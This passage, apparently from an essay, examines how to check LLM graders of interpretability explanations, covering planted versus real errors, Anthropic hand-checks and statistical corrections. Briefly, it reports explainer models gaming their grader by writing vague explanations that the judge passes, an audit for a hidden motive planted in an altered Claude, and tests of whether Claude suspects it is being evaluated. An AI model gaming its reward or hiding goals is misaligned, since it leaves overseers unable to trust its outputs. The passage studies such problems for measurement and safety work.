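Planted errors that closely resemble real ones can still be misleading. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models to notice planted mistakes in multiplication problems and Sudoku puzzles. They tested these models on real mistakes made by copies trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Gemma 3 noticed 83 percent of the planted mistakes but only 20 percent of the real ones, even though the program that planted mistakes could reproduce 99 percent of a sample of real ones exactly. Qwen2.5's rate fell less, from 100 to 78 percent. Wu and colleagues think the rates fell because real mistakes depend on context, occurring where the model is prone to them. Graders that haven't trained on planted errors may show a smaller gap.

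In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they appeared as outside input. Testing a model with planted errors in a new conversation may therefore overestimate how well it will grade explanations in the conversation where it wrote them.

Bad explanations that the model really wrote, such as feature labels that recorded activations have shown to be wrong, make a better test.

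### Two hand-checks at Anthropic

Researchers can check a model's grades against a small sample graded by hand. In Anthropic's paper on natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often explanations of Claude's activations suggested that Claude suspected a test. They had a model flag the explanations that did. Two of the authors also graded 186 explanations by hand, and their grades matched the model's 97 percent of the time.

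The 97 percent agreement is good evidence that the model reads the explanations as the authors do. It isn't evidence that Claude suspected anything, because the authors and the model were reading the same text. The agreement rate alone also doesn't determine the model's sensitivity or specificity. There were about six disagreements. If only 20 explanations had mentioned a test and the model had missed six of them, its sensitivity would be 70 percent.

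False alarms are an even greater concern, because the team counted a whole transcript as showing suspicion if the model flagged any of 50 explanations from it. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of explanations independently, it would flag 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, of transcripts that show no suspicion. A sample of 186 is too small to rule out a 1 percent rate. The team got more informative evidence from 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude for coding. The model flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it probably wrongly flags far fewer than 1 percent of explanations from ordinary coding work.

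The second hand-check concerned the automated auditor that tried to uncover a hidden motive in an altered version of Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the auditor's reports. Two authors graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs. They then used those instructions for every report without further changes.

Freezing the instructions was sensible because it kept the team from adjusting them later to favor a particular result. But the match on those 22 reports is weak evidence of accuracy, since the team kept making changes until they got it. They could have tested the frozen grader on new reports, though even a perfect record on 22 of them would be compatible with an error rate as high as 13 percent.

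The audit results fill part of this gap. Opus credited less than 3 percent of the auditor's attempts when the auditor had neither the autoencoder nor access to the training data, so it can't have wrongly passed many of those reports. Reports made with the autoencoder may be different, because they cite explanations of the model's activations. An earlier version of the grader gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so the team added an instruction to credit it. That instruction may be fair, but only a new hand-check of the reports made with the autoencoder would show whether Opus now gives them too much credit.

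### When the outsiders are wrong or unsure

Both corrections treat the outsiders' grades as the truth, so they estimate the share of explanations the outsiders would pass. Suppose half the explanations are good, and the outsiders pass all of those as well as a fifth of the bad ones. Even with unlimited outside grades, the corrected rate will be 60 percent. If outsiders only read the explanations, they are judging plausibility, and no correction can make their grades measure faithfulness.

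Outside judges can even be less accurate than the model they are checking. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), human contractors with Python experience caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did, despite spending a median of 50 minutes on each task. The contractors sometimes lacked the specialized knowledge a task required.

The outside grades may also not be fully independent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the form people filled in showed the judge's verdict, which may have pulled their grades toward it. This would make the judge look more accurate than it was, so the correction would be too small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), only 15 of the 54 reference items had human scores, and a model calibrated on those scores labeled the other 39.

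When outside judges can't decide whether an explanation is good, recording their uncertainty is better than forcing a verdict. If they find 90 of 200 explanations good and 90 bad, and are unsure about 20, between 45 and 55 percent of the sample is good. Judging more explanations would reduce the sampling error, but narrowing this range would take better evidence about each explanation or a clearer definition of "good".

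### When the grader's error rates shift

A grader may reject one kind of bad label, such as "names of fruit", but accept another, such as a label that is slightly too broad. A random sample of the whole collection still gives the right overall rate on average, because it contains both kinds in their usual proportions. But the grader's error rates from that sample may be wrong for a particular kind of explanation, or for a later collection with a different mix.

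Self-preference creates the same problem. Suppose the lenient grader's specificity is 0.50 on other models' explanations but 0.30 on its own. If researchers use the higher figure to correct its self-grades, they will conclude that 75 percent of its explanations are good, when the correct figure is 50 percent.

Correcting two models' grades with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. In the single-author preprint *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions from an exam-style benchmark. Gemma 3 12B's actual accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but Mistral's uncorrected grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49 points.

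The correction failed because Mistral could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction's denominator was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. On math questions, where the two models were almost equal, the grader's error rates for them looked similar enough to use a single correction, but that correction still wrongly favored Qwen. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates separately for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when those rates are high or differ widely.

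Sampling each kind of explanation separately takes more outside grades to reach the same precision. If researchers divide 200 outside grades equally among five kinds, each kind gets 40, and the margin of error from those grades alone grows from about 7 points to about 15.

### When the grade becomes a training target

Error rates can also change when developers train on the grades. If they reward an explainer whenever the grader passes its explanation, the explainer can get more reward by writing better explanations or by writing bad ones that the grader is more likely to pass.

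Suppose training doesn't change how many explanations are good, but the lenient grader now passes 86 percent of the bad ones, up from 70 percent. Its overall pass rate rises from 80 to 88 percent. With the old error rates, the corrected rate is (0.88 + 0.30 − 1) ÷ 0.20, or 90 percent. The share of good explanations therefore seems to have risen from 50 to 90 percent, although it is still 50 percent.

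Results from training natural language autoencoders give some reason to expect such shifts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing in the explanations got steadily worse during training, even as the reconstructions improved. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an explainer throughout training for explanations that a judge rated accurate, it learned to write vague ones.

Outsiders therefore have to grade a new random sample after training. In the example, they would find that about half the explanations are good. The self-grades would add almost nothing to this estimate, because the model now passes good and bad explanations at nearly the same rate. Developers also have to keep the outside grades out of training. If they adjust the explainer until it does well on the outsiders' sample, those grades become a target too, and developers can then check for improvement only on explanations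 that played no part in the adjustments.
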